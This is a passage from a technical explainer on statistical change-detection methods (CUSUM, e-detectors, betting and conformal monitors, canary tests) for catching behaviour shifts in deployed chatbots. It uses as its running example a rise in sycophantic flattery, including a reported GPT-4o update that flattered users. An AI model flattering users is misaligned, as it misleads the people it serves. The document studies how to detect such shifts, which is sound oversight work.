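The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of delay. Setting the derivative with respect to $A$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{c_F}{A^2} + \frac{\rho\, c_D}{D A} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{c_F\, D}{\rho\, c_D}.$$

Suppose that a false alarm costs $1,000 of engineers' time, each hour of an undetected shift costs $500, or $0.50 per scored reply, and a change comes every two million replies, roughly every 12 weeks. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the best ARL is

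$$A = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.00793 \times 2{,}000{,}000}{0.50} \approx 32 \text{ million replies},$$

or one false alarm every 3.6 years. The guaranteed threshold is 17.3 and the delay is about 2,180 replies. For each real change, the company would lose about $1,090 to delay and spend about $63 on false alarms.

Long intervals between false alarms cost the company less overall because delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. With an ARL of a million, the company would save about $220 in delay per change but spend about $2,000 on false alarms. Setting the ARL too high is also safer than setting it too low, because an ARL ten times higher than the best value adds about $90 to the cost of each change, while one ten times lower adds about $420.

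The formula also gives a higher ARL for shifts that are easier to detect, since raising it then delays detection by fewer replies. But the harm per reply is unlikely to be the same for every shift. If a rise to 50% does far more damage than a rise to 4%, it should have a separate detector set for that greater harm. The frequency of changes is also a guess, especially for a company that has never measured the behavior. But an error by a factor of two in any of these inputs changes the threshold by only 0.7 and the delay by about 90 replies.

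Sometimes the maximum delay is fixed first, rather than the false alarm rate, for example because a hospital can tolerate a faulty assistant for an hour at most. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* takes this approach, setting a required delay and minimizing false alarms across the possible baselines. In the running example, with a known baseline, a limit of 1,000 replies allows an ARL of about 1.2 million if the company finds the threshold by simulation. A limit of 500 would reduce the ARL to about 20,000, or about one false alarm every 20 hours. To get fewer false alarms without a longer delay, the company would have to score more replies per hour or find a better judge.

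### Lowering the threshold after a release

*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) suggests that a method using more accurate information about when changes can occur should detect them faster than CUSUM, which is optimal when no such information is available. A company's release dates are one example of this information.

Just knowing how often changes happen is little help. In Shiryaev's problem, if each reply has a probability $\rho$ of being the first after the change, the delay is roughly

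$$\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{D + |\ln(1-\rho)|}.$$

With one change per two million replies, the extra term is 0.0000005, compared with 0.00793 from the scores. Prior knowledge helps when it concentrates the probability of a change on a few moments.

Suppose that one release in 20 raises flattery from 2% to 4%, and the company wants to be 90% sure of a shift before it raises an alarm. At the moment of release, the odds of a shift are 1 to 19. The scores must raise them to 9 to 1, a factor of 171, which takes 5.1 units of evidence, or about 650 replies. If a change could instead begin at any reply, with a probability of one in two million each time, the same certainty could take up to 16.7 units of evidence, or about 2,100 replies. A company could run both calculations side by side, but it would need to count edits to system prompts, settings and server configurations as releases.

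For the same ARL, a lower threshold just after a release makes an immediate shift easier to catch but slows the detection of later ones. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) compares two Shewhart charts for normally distributed scores, both with an ARL of 100. The first keeps its alarm limit at 2.33 standard deviations above the baseline, while the second uses 1.28 for the first observation and 2.36 after that. If the average has risen by one standard deviation from the start, the second chart has a 39% chance of catching the shift at the first observation, compared with 9% for the first chart. For later shifts, the second chart's average delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 observations instead of 10.8.

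The second chart also has a 10% chance of a false alarm at its first observation. If the company made 50 releases a year and restarted the chart at each one, it would get about five false alarms a year from first observations alone. That may be worthwhile if someone is already watching the release and can quickly roll it back. But both charts have an ARL of 100, so the ARL doesn't show this difference between them.

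### Is the ARL a good measure of false alarms?

A detector with a high average run length (ARL) can still raise false alarms early in many runs. Ramdas gives the example of a detector that raises a false alarm at the first observation half the time and at the seventh otherwise, so its ARL is 4. Similarly, a detector could have an ARL of a million replies and still raise a false alarm at the first reply half the time, as long as it stayed silent for about two million replies in the other runs.

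CUSUM can't behave this badly. With a threshold of $\ln A$, the argument from the Shiryaev–Roberts total also shows that

$$P_\infty(\tau \le t) \le \frac{t}{A}$$

for every number of replies $t$. With $A$ at a million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 24,000 replies, or one day, is at most 2.4%. Ramdas proves that this protection holds for every e-detector, even if the company decides when to stop monitoring on the basis of the scores.

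*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with independent scores, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed. If the true ARL is 42 days, the chance of a false alarm is about 15% within the first week and 50% within 29 days, so an early false alarm isn't a sign of a badly set threshold. The exponential shape is also the main argument for using the ARL, because the average then determines the probability of a false alarm over any period.

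Real data may trigger more alarms than theory predicts. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a detector to blood tests from patients who had had heart attacks. With an ARL of about 180 measurements, theory gave a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, but the detector raised an alarm for 39% of the patients who survived. At a higher threshold, with an ARL of about 1,203, the predicted rate was 5% and the actual rate was 23%. The paper's explanation is that survivors' potassium levels also changed, though by less. Many of the alarms thus detected real changes but were useless as warnings. Monitoring a deployed model could easily produce the same result, since companies make many small changes that move a score without harming anyone. A higher threshold helps only partly, because a small shift that persists will eventually trigger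 an alarm anyway.

When scores depend on one another, a large ARL no longer guarantees a low probability of false alarms in every period, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015). If a joke prompt that invites flattery spreads among users for a day, a detector might give several false alarms that day and then none for months. The average would look fine, but engineers might stop trusting the alarms.

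Polunchenko and colleagues describe an alternative that limits the chance of a false alarm in any window of $m$ observations, given that none has come before it:

$$\sup_{k\ge 0} P_\infty(k < \tau \le k+m \mid \tau > k) \le \alpha.$$

This is generally a stricter requirement than a minimum ARL. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two other requirements, which limit the probability of a false alarm by a fixed date or over the entire life of the detector. The lifetime limit does not suit a service with no planned end, because the detector has to spread a fixed false-alarm probability over an unlimited number of replies. Its threshold must keep rising, so later changes take longer to catch.

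A company will probably find a limit on false alarms per day or per week easiest to use, since it corresponds to how many investigations the staff can handle. The company can estimate its detector's false alarm rate by running the detector over several months of old scores from periods without known changes, restarting it after each alarm, and looking at the worst week as well as the average.

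## What if nobody knows in advance what will change?

The detectors described so far track a score that someone chose beforehand. OpenAI had no score for flattery when it launched its GPT-4o update, so it had nothing suitable to run a CUSUM on. A company could track something broader, such as the length of replies or their average embedding, but a broad score usually reveals any particular shift more slowly. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this the sensitivity-breadth trade-off in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*.

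Detection can be hopeless if the score is poorly matched to the change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that turning replies into scores can never increase the KL divergence, and usually reduces it. Suppose flattery rises from 2% to 4% of replies, and 60% of flattering replies exceed 300 words, compared with 50% of other replies. The share of long replies then rises only from 50.2% to 50.4%. With an ARL of a million, a CUSUM on length would need about 1.7 million replies to detect the change, compared with about 1,740 for a CUSUM on flattery.

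Detectors based on betting reduce this problem. They can easily combine many scores and change what they test for as data arrive, while still limiting false alarms.

### Betting against "no change"

Suppose a monitor starts with one dollar of pretend money and bets on each reply's score before the reply arrives. The terms of the bets keep the money from growing on average while the model's behavior stays the same. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change.

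In the flattery example, let $f(X)$ be 1 if the judge flags reply $X$ and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline average is 0.02, so the return on a bet is $r = f(X) - 0.02$, and each reply multiplies the monitor's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda r,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the stake. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a flagged reply multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and an unflagged one by 0.99. At the baseline rate the average multiplier is

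$$0.02 \times 1.49 + 0.98 \times 0.99 = 1.$$

If the rate rises to 4%, the average multiplier becomes 1.01 and the wealth tends to grow exponentially.

With a stake of about 1.02, the multipliers become 2 and 0.98, which are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses for this shift. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to spot AI agents' failing runs early, and proves that using the likelihood ratio as the multiplier makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average. But computing that ratio requires knowing both distributions. After a rise to 4%, the logarithm of wealth grows about four-fifths as fast with $\lambda = 0.5$ as with the best bet. After a rise to 50%, the bet with $\lambda = 0.5$ needs about 71 replies to reach the wealth that the best bet for that rise reaches in 11.

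The simpler bet needs much less information. It is fair as long as the expected score of the next reply, given everything before it, is at most 0.02. The scores don't have to be independent or follow a known distribution. But if clusters of flattering replies push the expected score above 0.02, the monitor has to adjust the bet's terms.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) tried this kind of bet on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the team was initially losing by at least one point per game on average and that no margin would exceed 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, their detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

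### A new bet at every reply

A single bet makes a poor monitor because it usually loses money before any change occurs, then has to win it back before it can raise an alarm. A CUSUM without its reset has the same problem. The bet's average wealth stays at one dollar only because rare lucky runs offset the usual losses.

Shin and colleagues therefore open a new bet, with a new dollar, at every reply. Whenever the change comes, one of the bets starts at that moment with its dollar intact. If $E_t^{(j)}$ is the wealth after reply $t$ of the bet that started at reply $j$, the monitor can track either the sum or the maximum:

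$$M_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} E_t^{(j)}, \qquad M_t^{\text{max}} = \max_{1\le j\le t} E_t^{(j)}.$$

The sum generalizes Shiryaev–Roberts and the maximum generalizes CUSUM. When all the bets use the same terms, the sum has a simple update:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t).$$

Both are e-detectors. An e-detector is a running total $M_t$, never negative, that satisfies

$$E_\infty[M_\tau] \le E_\infty[\tau]$$

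for every stopping rule $\tau$ that uses only the data so far. The subscript again means that no change ever comes. By reply $\tau$ the monitor has put in $\tau$ dollars. No bet gains money on average, so the expected total wealth can't exceed the expected number of dollars put in. The maximum satisfies the same condition because no single bet can be worth more than all of them together.

The false-alarm guarantee follows in one line. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$ at the alarm, and

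$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le E_\infty[M_\tau] \le E_\infty[\tau] = \text{ARL}.$$

A threshold of a million dollars therefore guarantees an ARL of at least a million replies, without any simulation.

At the same threshold, the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum, and Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the company doesn't know the baseline well. If the monitor staked nothing, every bet would stay at one dollar, so the sum would reach a million after a million replies while the maximum would stay at one. A company that could simulate the baseline accurately might therefore set a much lower threshold for the maximum.

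### Averaging several detectors

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, because if each one's expected value at the stopping time is at most $E_\infty[\tau]$, so is the average's. A company can run separate detectors for flattery, refusals and reply length, and raise an alarm when their average reaches $1/\alpha$. The guarantee holds even if the scores are strongly related.

If only one of $K$ detectors responds to a change, it has to reach $K/\alpha$ to bring the average up to $1/\alpha$. Each detector would need the same threshold if the company ran all $K$ separately, so averaging is no slower, and it is faster if several scores shift together.

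The weights needn't be equal. If the flattery detector had half of the total weight, it would need only about 90 more replies than it would alone. The company could divide the other half among broader detectors to watch for unexpected shifts.

Shin and colleagues warn that watching only the detector with the most money is not generally valid. Suppose two people each bet a dollar on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails. The winner ends up with two dollars and the loser with nothing, so their average wealth is always one dollar. But someone who looked only at the richer person would see a doubled dollar however the coin landed, and would conclude that the coin was unfair.

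Averaging also helps when the company knows which behavior to watch but not how large the shift will be. The company can average detectors designed for several sizes of shift, rather than search for the best-fitting size as the generalized likelihood ratio does. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and on how clearly changed behavior differs from normal behavior.

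### Letting the monitor choose what to look for

Averaging still requires a list of scores, but a monitor can also create new ones as it runs. Each bet only has to be fair for the next reply, so the monitor can use all the earlier replies to choose what to bet on. If recent replies look unusually formal, it can bet that the next one will be formal too. Setting fair terms is difficult, though, because nobody knows the baseline average of a new score.

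Zhou and colleagues estimate this average from a calibration set, a sample $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ from before the change. If $f_t$ is the score that the monitor has chosen for item $t$, the return is

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i).$$

The monitor must not use the calibration set to choose $f_t$. Otherwise it could learn to give those examples low scores, and every new item would look like a win.

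In their experiments, a program called a bettor updates $f_t$ as the data arrive. It estimates when a change most likely happened, then trains a simple classifier to tell items after that date from items before it. The classifier's output for the next item becomes the score, and the stake stays at 0.5.

Each bettor's classifier receives a different input. One uses embeddings of the text or images. Another uses the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each embedding down into a few active features. The concept bettor uses answers to yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. The model first lists key phrases for each item. Other software then groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The model writes questions about these topics and answers them for each past item, and the bettor selects at most four.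 An ensemble averages the embedding and concept detectors.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran monitors with fixed scores, such as distance from the calibration set's average embedding or similarity to a written description of the shift. They also ran an "oracle", whose score used the true difference between embeddings before and after the change. The calibration set had 30 items throughout.

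| Data | Change | Fastest detector, oracle excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance, 52% to 88% | Concept bettor, then the ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills, 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then the concept bettor |
| Bird photographs | White crowns, 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then the concept bettor |
| Edits to clinical notes | Update to an AI scribe | Ensemble and embedding bettor |

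On the restaurant reviews, the concept bettor learned to check whether a review mentioned ambiance or atmosphere, and it detected the shift only slightly more slowly than the oracle. The fixed monitor with a written description of the ambiance shift was slow, because knowing the shift in advance doesn't help much if the score captures it badly. Every bettor learned the white-crown shift easily and detected it much faster than the fixed monitors.

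The clinical data came from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes of patients' visits and clinicians correct them. Each item recorded the edits to one draft in the rheumatology department. The vendor updated the scribe's model on February 25, 2026, but disclosed only the date. All the adaptive detectors flagged the change sooner than the fixed ones. The update had altered the general structure of the drafts and made them shorter, and embeddings revealed this broad change sooner than a handful of questions did.

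The concept bettor explained the change better. Questions about unneeded content in the drafts, or about edits to remove it, applied to an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. This matched the rheumatologists' reports, and the hospital's AI operations team found these results more useful than an alarm based on embeddings. Questions about clinical corrections applied slightly more often after the update (61%, up from 56%), so the hospital couldn't conclude from the alarm alone that the update was an improvement. Zhou and colleagues caution that a concept can shift along with a change without causing it.

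### Is a calibration set of 30 enough?

Zhou and colleagues' guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that any shortfall of the ARL below $1/\alpha$ shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. It also assumes that the items are independent and that the possible classifiers are not too complex. The experiments met the independence condition because the researchers built each stream by drawing items at random from a pool. Even the clinical notes were not in their original order, so the results don't show how well the method works when several similar notes from one doctor arrive in a row.

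In simulations with calibration sets of 10 to 1,000 items, the ARL exceeded its target in every case except a set of 10 with a target of 10,000. With a target of 300, a calibration set of 30 items led to false alarms at about the same times as knowing the baseline exactly. The bettors that don't use a language model also met their targets on unchanged reviews and photographs. Zhou and colleagues did not run the concept bettor on unchanged streams, but argue that the same safeguards protect it.

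Thirty items would be far too few for a rare behavior and a high ARL. If the judge flags 2% of normal replies, a random set of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no flagged reply. In that case the estimated baseline is zero. With a stake of 0.5, each flagged reply then multiplies wealth by 1.5, and each unflagged one leaves it unchanged. Wealth would reach a million dollars after about 1,100 replies, even though nothing had changed in the model's behavior. To avoid this, the company would need a calibration set of thousands of replies, much like the baseline sample for a CUSUM.

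The concept bettor also costs more to run. The median cost of calls to the language model was $2.26 for a stream of 350 reviews and $13.59 for a stream of 250 clinical notes. The bettor placed no bets on the first 30 reviews or photographs, or the first 75 notes, because it needed some data to learn from. The model that answers the questions, like a judge model, must stay the same throughout.

### How do ranks and kernels compare?

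Conformal test martingales track the winnings from bets on how each new score ranks among the earlier ones. Kernel detectors compare whole samples using a measure of similarity. Neither requires a guess about the form of the change, but both depend on how well the chosen score or embedding represents the replies.

| Detector | Needed from before the change | Assumption while nothing changes | Main cause of delay |
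|---|---|---|---|
| E-detector with a fixed score | A limit on the score's average | The expected next score stays within the limit | The score barely reflects the shift |
| Adaptive bettor | A calibration set | Independent items from one distribution | The bettor has to learn the shift |
| Conformal test martingale | Earlier scores in the stream | The order of the scores carries no information | Old losses, and new behavior entering the comparison |
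| Kernel detector | Earlier replies, or for some methods a separate sample | Independent replies from one distribution | A narrow shift is diluted in a broad comparison |

The conformal method computes, for each new score $X_n$,

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n: X_i < X_n\} + U_n\,\#\{i \le n: X_i = X_n\}}{n},$$

where $U_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the order of the scores carries no information, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, and $p_n$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the baseline distribution. The monitor can then bet fairly without knowing that distribution. For example, it could multiply its wealth by $2p_n$, which averages 1 and rewards unusually high scores.

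*Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2024) shows that, with a suitable bet, conformal CUSUM has exactly the same false-alarm behavior as ordinary CUSUM with a known baseline. Its weakness is that scores from after a change gradually become part of the baseline. In one simulation, a yes-or-no score had a 50% chance of being "yes" for 1,000 observations and a 60% chance for the next 1,000. The evidence grew after the change, but its growth slowed or stopped as the new scores accumulated. A company that starts monitoring shortly before a bad update may therefore have little time to detect it.

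Conformal methods can also be slow to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which a single bet, running from the start, almost always takes more than 9% of the time before a late change to detect it. If the change came after a million normal replies, detection would almost always take more than 90,000 further replies. Standard conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts do better, but their delay can still grow with the square root of the ARL instead of its logarithm.

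Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's method starts a new set of bets at every reply and uses recent ranks to learn what to bet on. When the ARL is high and the change comes late enough, its delay approaches $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$, the lower limit even for a detector that knows both distributions. This holds only if the score preserves all the relevant information in the replies. In their simulations, which used a simpler version without the learning step, restarting the bets made the delay up to about 350 times shorter than with a single bet. As written, the full algorithm updates about 500,000 bets at the thousandth reply, so a busy service would need a version that takes less computation.

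Kernel detectors start from a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two replies are, usually by comparing their embeddings. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between old replies $X$ and new replies $Y$ satisfies

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent replies from the same two distributions. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group but 0.55 between them, the squared discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10, or 0.10. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, explain that for a suitable kernel the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Such a detector can in principle notice any change that affects the embeddings.

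Many kernel detectors need a stored sample of normal data. The detector in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) compares new observations with such a sample and looks for differences larger than a user-set threshold. Others need a window length, which is hard to choose in advance. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun avoid both requirements by comparing the latest 2 replies with everything before them, then the latest 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million replies, this takes fewer than 20 comparisons per new reply. The detector in Jiang and Bodenham's *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) instead automatically reduces the weight of old data faster when new data look different.

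The MMD measures every kind of difference between two samples, so a shift in one narrow behavior can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in everything else. The adaptive bettors are meant to address this by learning which difference matters, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare them with a kernel detector. A broad detector will also respond to changes in what users ask about, even if the deployed system has not changed.

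## How can one tell whether the model changed or its users did?

The flagged rate in live traffic depends on both what people ask and how the model answers. Suppose a judge model flags 8% of replies in emotional-support conversations as flattering and 1% of other replies. If support conversations grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.7% to 2.4%, even though the model has not changed. A CUSUM designed for a rise of that size, with a guaranteed average run length (ARL) of a million, would raise an alarm after about 10,600 replies, or 11 hours at 1,000 scored replies an hour.

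| Situation | Support share of traffic | Flagged in support | Flagged elsewhere | Overall rate | Rate at the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 8% | 1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| More support conversations | 20% | 8% | 1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| More flattering model | 10% | 15% | 1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| More flattering model, fewer support conversations | 6.4% | 12% | 1% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

In the last row, the model has become clearly worse in support conversations, but the overall rate hasn't changed, so a detector run on all traffic would not raise an alert.

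The mix of conversations changes all the time. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by topic in *It's About Time*. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, religion and philosophy rose late at night, and relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. Between January and September, programming also became less common relative to society, culture and history. The study ranks topics instead of giving their shares of traffic, so we can't use it to estimate how far these swings would move a flagged rate.

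A change in users can cause problems even if the model stays the same. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small models on real prompts from different periods. On prompts from month 7, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons with one trained on months 0 to 7, and tied 15%. An alarm caused by new kinds of questions may therefore deserve a response, but rolling back the latest update won't help.

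### Comparing similar conversations

The simplest remedy is to run a separate detector for each type of conversation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest grouping live interactions by meaning when they vary a lot or data are scarce. If flattery in support conversations rises from 8% to 12%, a CUSUM on those conversations alone needs about 1,450 replies to detect the change, which takes 14.5 hours at 100 replies an hour. A CUSUM on all traffic would take about 31 hours, even if the mix of conversations stayed the same.

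Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that grouping assumes conversations of the same type are equivalent. Suppose that half of support conversations concern grief, with 4% of replies flagged, and half concern relationship trouble, with 12% flagged. If relationship trouble grows to three-quarters of support conversations around Valentine's Day, the overall rate for support conversations rises from 8% to 10%, again with no change in the model. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer replies in each. Assigning the type from the user's first message also helps, because later messages partly reflect what the model has said.

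Hospitals use the risk-adjusted CUSUM to deal with the same problem when they monitor surgeons. In its usual form, it looks for a change in the odds of a bad outcome, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the patient's baseline risk. To detect a doubling of the odds, it adds

$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ for a bad outcome and } -\ln(1+p) \text{ for a good one.}$$

When the chart is applied to flattery, a flagged support reply adds 0.62 to the sum and an unflagged one subtracts 0.077. For other replies, the amounts are 0.68 and 0.010. Extra support conversations therefore lower the sum on average, as long as 8% of their replies are flagged. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend this chart for monitoring surgery after comparing it in simulations with a widely used graphical display.

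The ARL guarantee holds for any mix if the baseline risks are right. The actual number of false alarms can still depend on the mix, which is the subject of *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*. A company that lowered its threshold based on simulations with one mix should therefore repeat them with others.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

A company that wants one overall figure can calculate what the flagged rate would have been at the old mix. If $w_k$ is the old share of conversation type $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is its current flagged rate, the adjusted rate is

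$$\hat r_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_k w_k \hat r_k.$$

When support conversations double to 20% of traffic, each support reply gets a weight of 0.5 and every other reply a weight of 1.125. In a sample of 1,000 replies, the judge flags 16 of the 200 support replies and 8 of the 800 others. The weighted total is 8 + 9 = 17, or 1.7%, the same rate as before the traffic changed.

The adjusted rate becomes noisy when a type of conversation grows rare. If support conversations fell to 1% of traffic, each of their replies would count ten times, and the standard error over 1,000 replies would rise from 0.40 to 0.90 percentage points. A new type has no old share, so it gets a weight of zero and doesn't affect the adjusted rate. Like grouping, the method can't correct for changes within a type.

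Sending each version of the model the same test prompts, or probes, rules out changes in users' prompts as the cause of any difference in its answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for leaving prompts unmatched, which makes it hard to tell a changed model from a changed context. However, matched prompts only show how the model answers those particular prompts.

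### Learning the weights from the data

Conformal monitors, which bet on how each new score ranks among earlier ones, normally respond to any change in the data. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, adapt them to tolerate mild changes in the inputs. For a chatbot, the input $x$ would be the prompt, perhaps as an embedding, and the outcome would be the judge's score. The method has four steps:

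1. One monitor watches only the inputs, while a second watches the scores of inputs and outcomes together.
2. If the input monitor crosses a threshold, the program freezes the set of earlier examples and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.
3. The classifier's output gives an estimate of $g(x)/f(x)$, the ratio of how common an input is now to how common it was before. Old examples that resemble current inputs get more weight.
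4. The second monitor ranks each new score $v$ using these weights, and bets on the result.

The weighted rank is

$$p = \sum_i \tilde w_i \bigl[\mathbf 1\{v_i > v\} + u\,\mathbf 1\{v_i = v\}\bigr], \qquad \tilde w_i \propto \frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)},$$

where the sum covers the earlier scores and the new one, the weights add up to 1, and $u$ breaks ties at random. If support conversations double from 10% to 20% of traffic, old support conversations get a relative weight of 2 and the others 0.89. As long as the weights are right and the model answers as before, $p$ is uniform and the bets don't gain money on average.

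An alarm from the second monitor alone suggests that the response to a given input has changed. If both monitors raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues attribute this to a change in the inputs too extreme for the weights to correct. But a new model deployed during a surge in support conversations would produce the same pattern. An alarm shows only that the responses have changed or the weights are wrong.

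Prinster and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that process tables and images. On health-spending data with a harmless change in inputs, the weighted monitor avoided the unnecessary alarms that the standard conformal monitor raised. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted monitor raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks errors directly. Both methods had a 1% limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm. When they were set to an ARL of 20,000 instead, the weighted monitor's advantage was smaller and disappeared on one dataset. Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work.

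### Keeping some users on the old version

These corrections all require knowing which features of a conversation matter. A company can avoid that requirement by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing the two groups over the same hours. A holiday or a popular joke prompt then affects both groups about equally. Zhou and colleagues note that a parallel stream of unchanged data makes detection simpler but that monitors usually lack one. A company that updates its own model can create this stream by keeping some users on the old version.

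Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, show how to make the comparison with counts alone. If a share $\rho$ of users has the new version and the two flagged rates are $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$, the probability that the next flagged reply comes from the new version is

$$\theta = \frac{\rho\, r_{\text{new}}}{\rho\, r_{\text{new}} + (1-\rho)\, r_{\text{old}}}.$$

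If both rates double at night, $\theta$ stays the same. With an even split and equal rates, each flagged reply is equally likely to come from either version. If the new version doubles the rate, two-thirds of flagged replies come from it. With Lindon and Malek's default bet and a 1% limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, detecting this takes roughly 120 independent flagged replies. For a rise from 2% to 4%, that means about 4,000 replies in the two groups combined, or four hours.

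Comparing the old and new versions can't reveal a fault in servers that both share, and if a release combines new weights with a new system prompt, it can't show which one caused the difference. The comparison also ends when the company retires the old version. The company can keep a small group on the old version for longer, but this makes detection slower, because a 5% control group needs about five times as much total traffic as an even split to detect the same difference.

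### How Netflix tests new software

The closest established practice is the staged release of ordinary software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes Netflix's canary tests, which give a new version to a small random group of users while a control group runs the existing one. Engineers used to check the results repeatedly to catch faults early, but their statistical tests were designed to be used only once, so the repeated checks produced too many false alarms.

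The replacement compares whole distributions, because a version can leave the average unchanged and still make the slowest cases worse. It draws a band around each group's cumulative distribution and raises an alarm when the bands no longer overlap at some point. After $n$ observations in a group, the band extends

$$\varepsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(en) + 0.8\ln(1612/a)}{n}}$$

in each direction, where $a$ is half of the permitted false-alarm probability. The guarantee covers the whole test, however often engineers look. With a limit of 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that the test will ever raise a false alarm on a given metric. Engineers can also end a test once the bands show that any difference is too small to matter.

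In one test, the new version made videos start more slowly, and the alarm came after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some videos from playing, and the alarm came after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old approach would have needed 30 minutes or more in each case. The count test later took less than a second to catch a fault that would have affected about 60% of devices. These are individual successes, so they don't show how often the tests miss a fault.

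A chatbot company shouldn't expect the same speeds. Netflix's software logs these events automatically, while flattery requires a judge, and the general test needs more data than necessary for rare yes-or-no scores. Its bands would need more than 90,000 replies per group to distinguish 2% flattery from 4%, compared with about 2,000 for the count test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that adjusting for other variables shortened a Netflix canary test. A chatbot company could adjust for each user's pre-release flagged rate to save time.

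Random assignment can also fail. Lindon and Malek give an example of a system that should split users 10%, 40% and 50% among three groups but splits them 10%, 30% and 60%. Their test detects the error after 144 users. Companies can run the test alongside the main comparison, since an unintended split may mean the groups are no longer comparable.

### When the metric is missing or users adapt

Randomization doesn't help if nobody measures the behavior that changes. Netflix measures starting delay only for videos that start, so a version that failed to play many videos could look fine. Netflix therefore also counts successful starts. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a comparison group but didn't measure flattery.

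Users who adapt to a new version cause a different problem. Suppose the new version is warmer, and its users respond by bringing it more personal troubles. Over two weeks, support conversations grow from 10% to 20% of its traffic, while the flagged rate stays at 8% for support conversations and 1% for all others. An hour-long canary test would show no difference. A two-week comparison would show a rise in the overall flagged rate from 1.7% to 2.4%, and because assignment was random, the company could attribute the rise to the new version. If analysts then corrected for conversation type, the difference would disappear.

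Both results would be correct. The model doesn't flatter people more often in a given kind of conversation, but its release has led to more flattery overall. The company should report both figures and adjust the overall comparison using only information from before the release. Even a long test can mislead if dissatisfied users leave one group, or if people in different groups share prompts.

### Daily and weekly cycles

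A regular cycle can make a detector with a fixed baseline unreliable. Suppose the judge flags 1.25% of replies during sixteen daytime hours and 3.5% during eight nighttime hours, when people bring more personal questions. With even traffic, the average is 2%. The usual CUSUM for a rise from 2% to 4% has a guaranteed ARL of 42 days at 1,000 replies an hour, but here it would raise about two false alarms every night. It would also be poor at detecting daytime changes, because even if flattery doubled from 1.25% to 2.5%, the rate would still be below the 2.9% at which the sum starts to climb.

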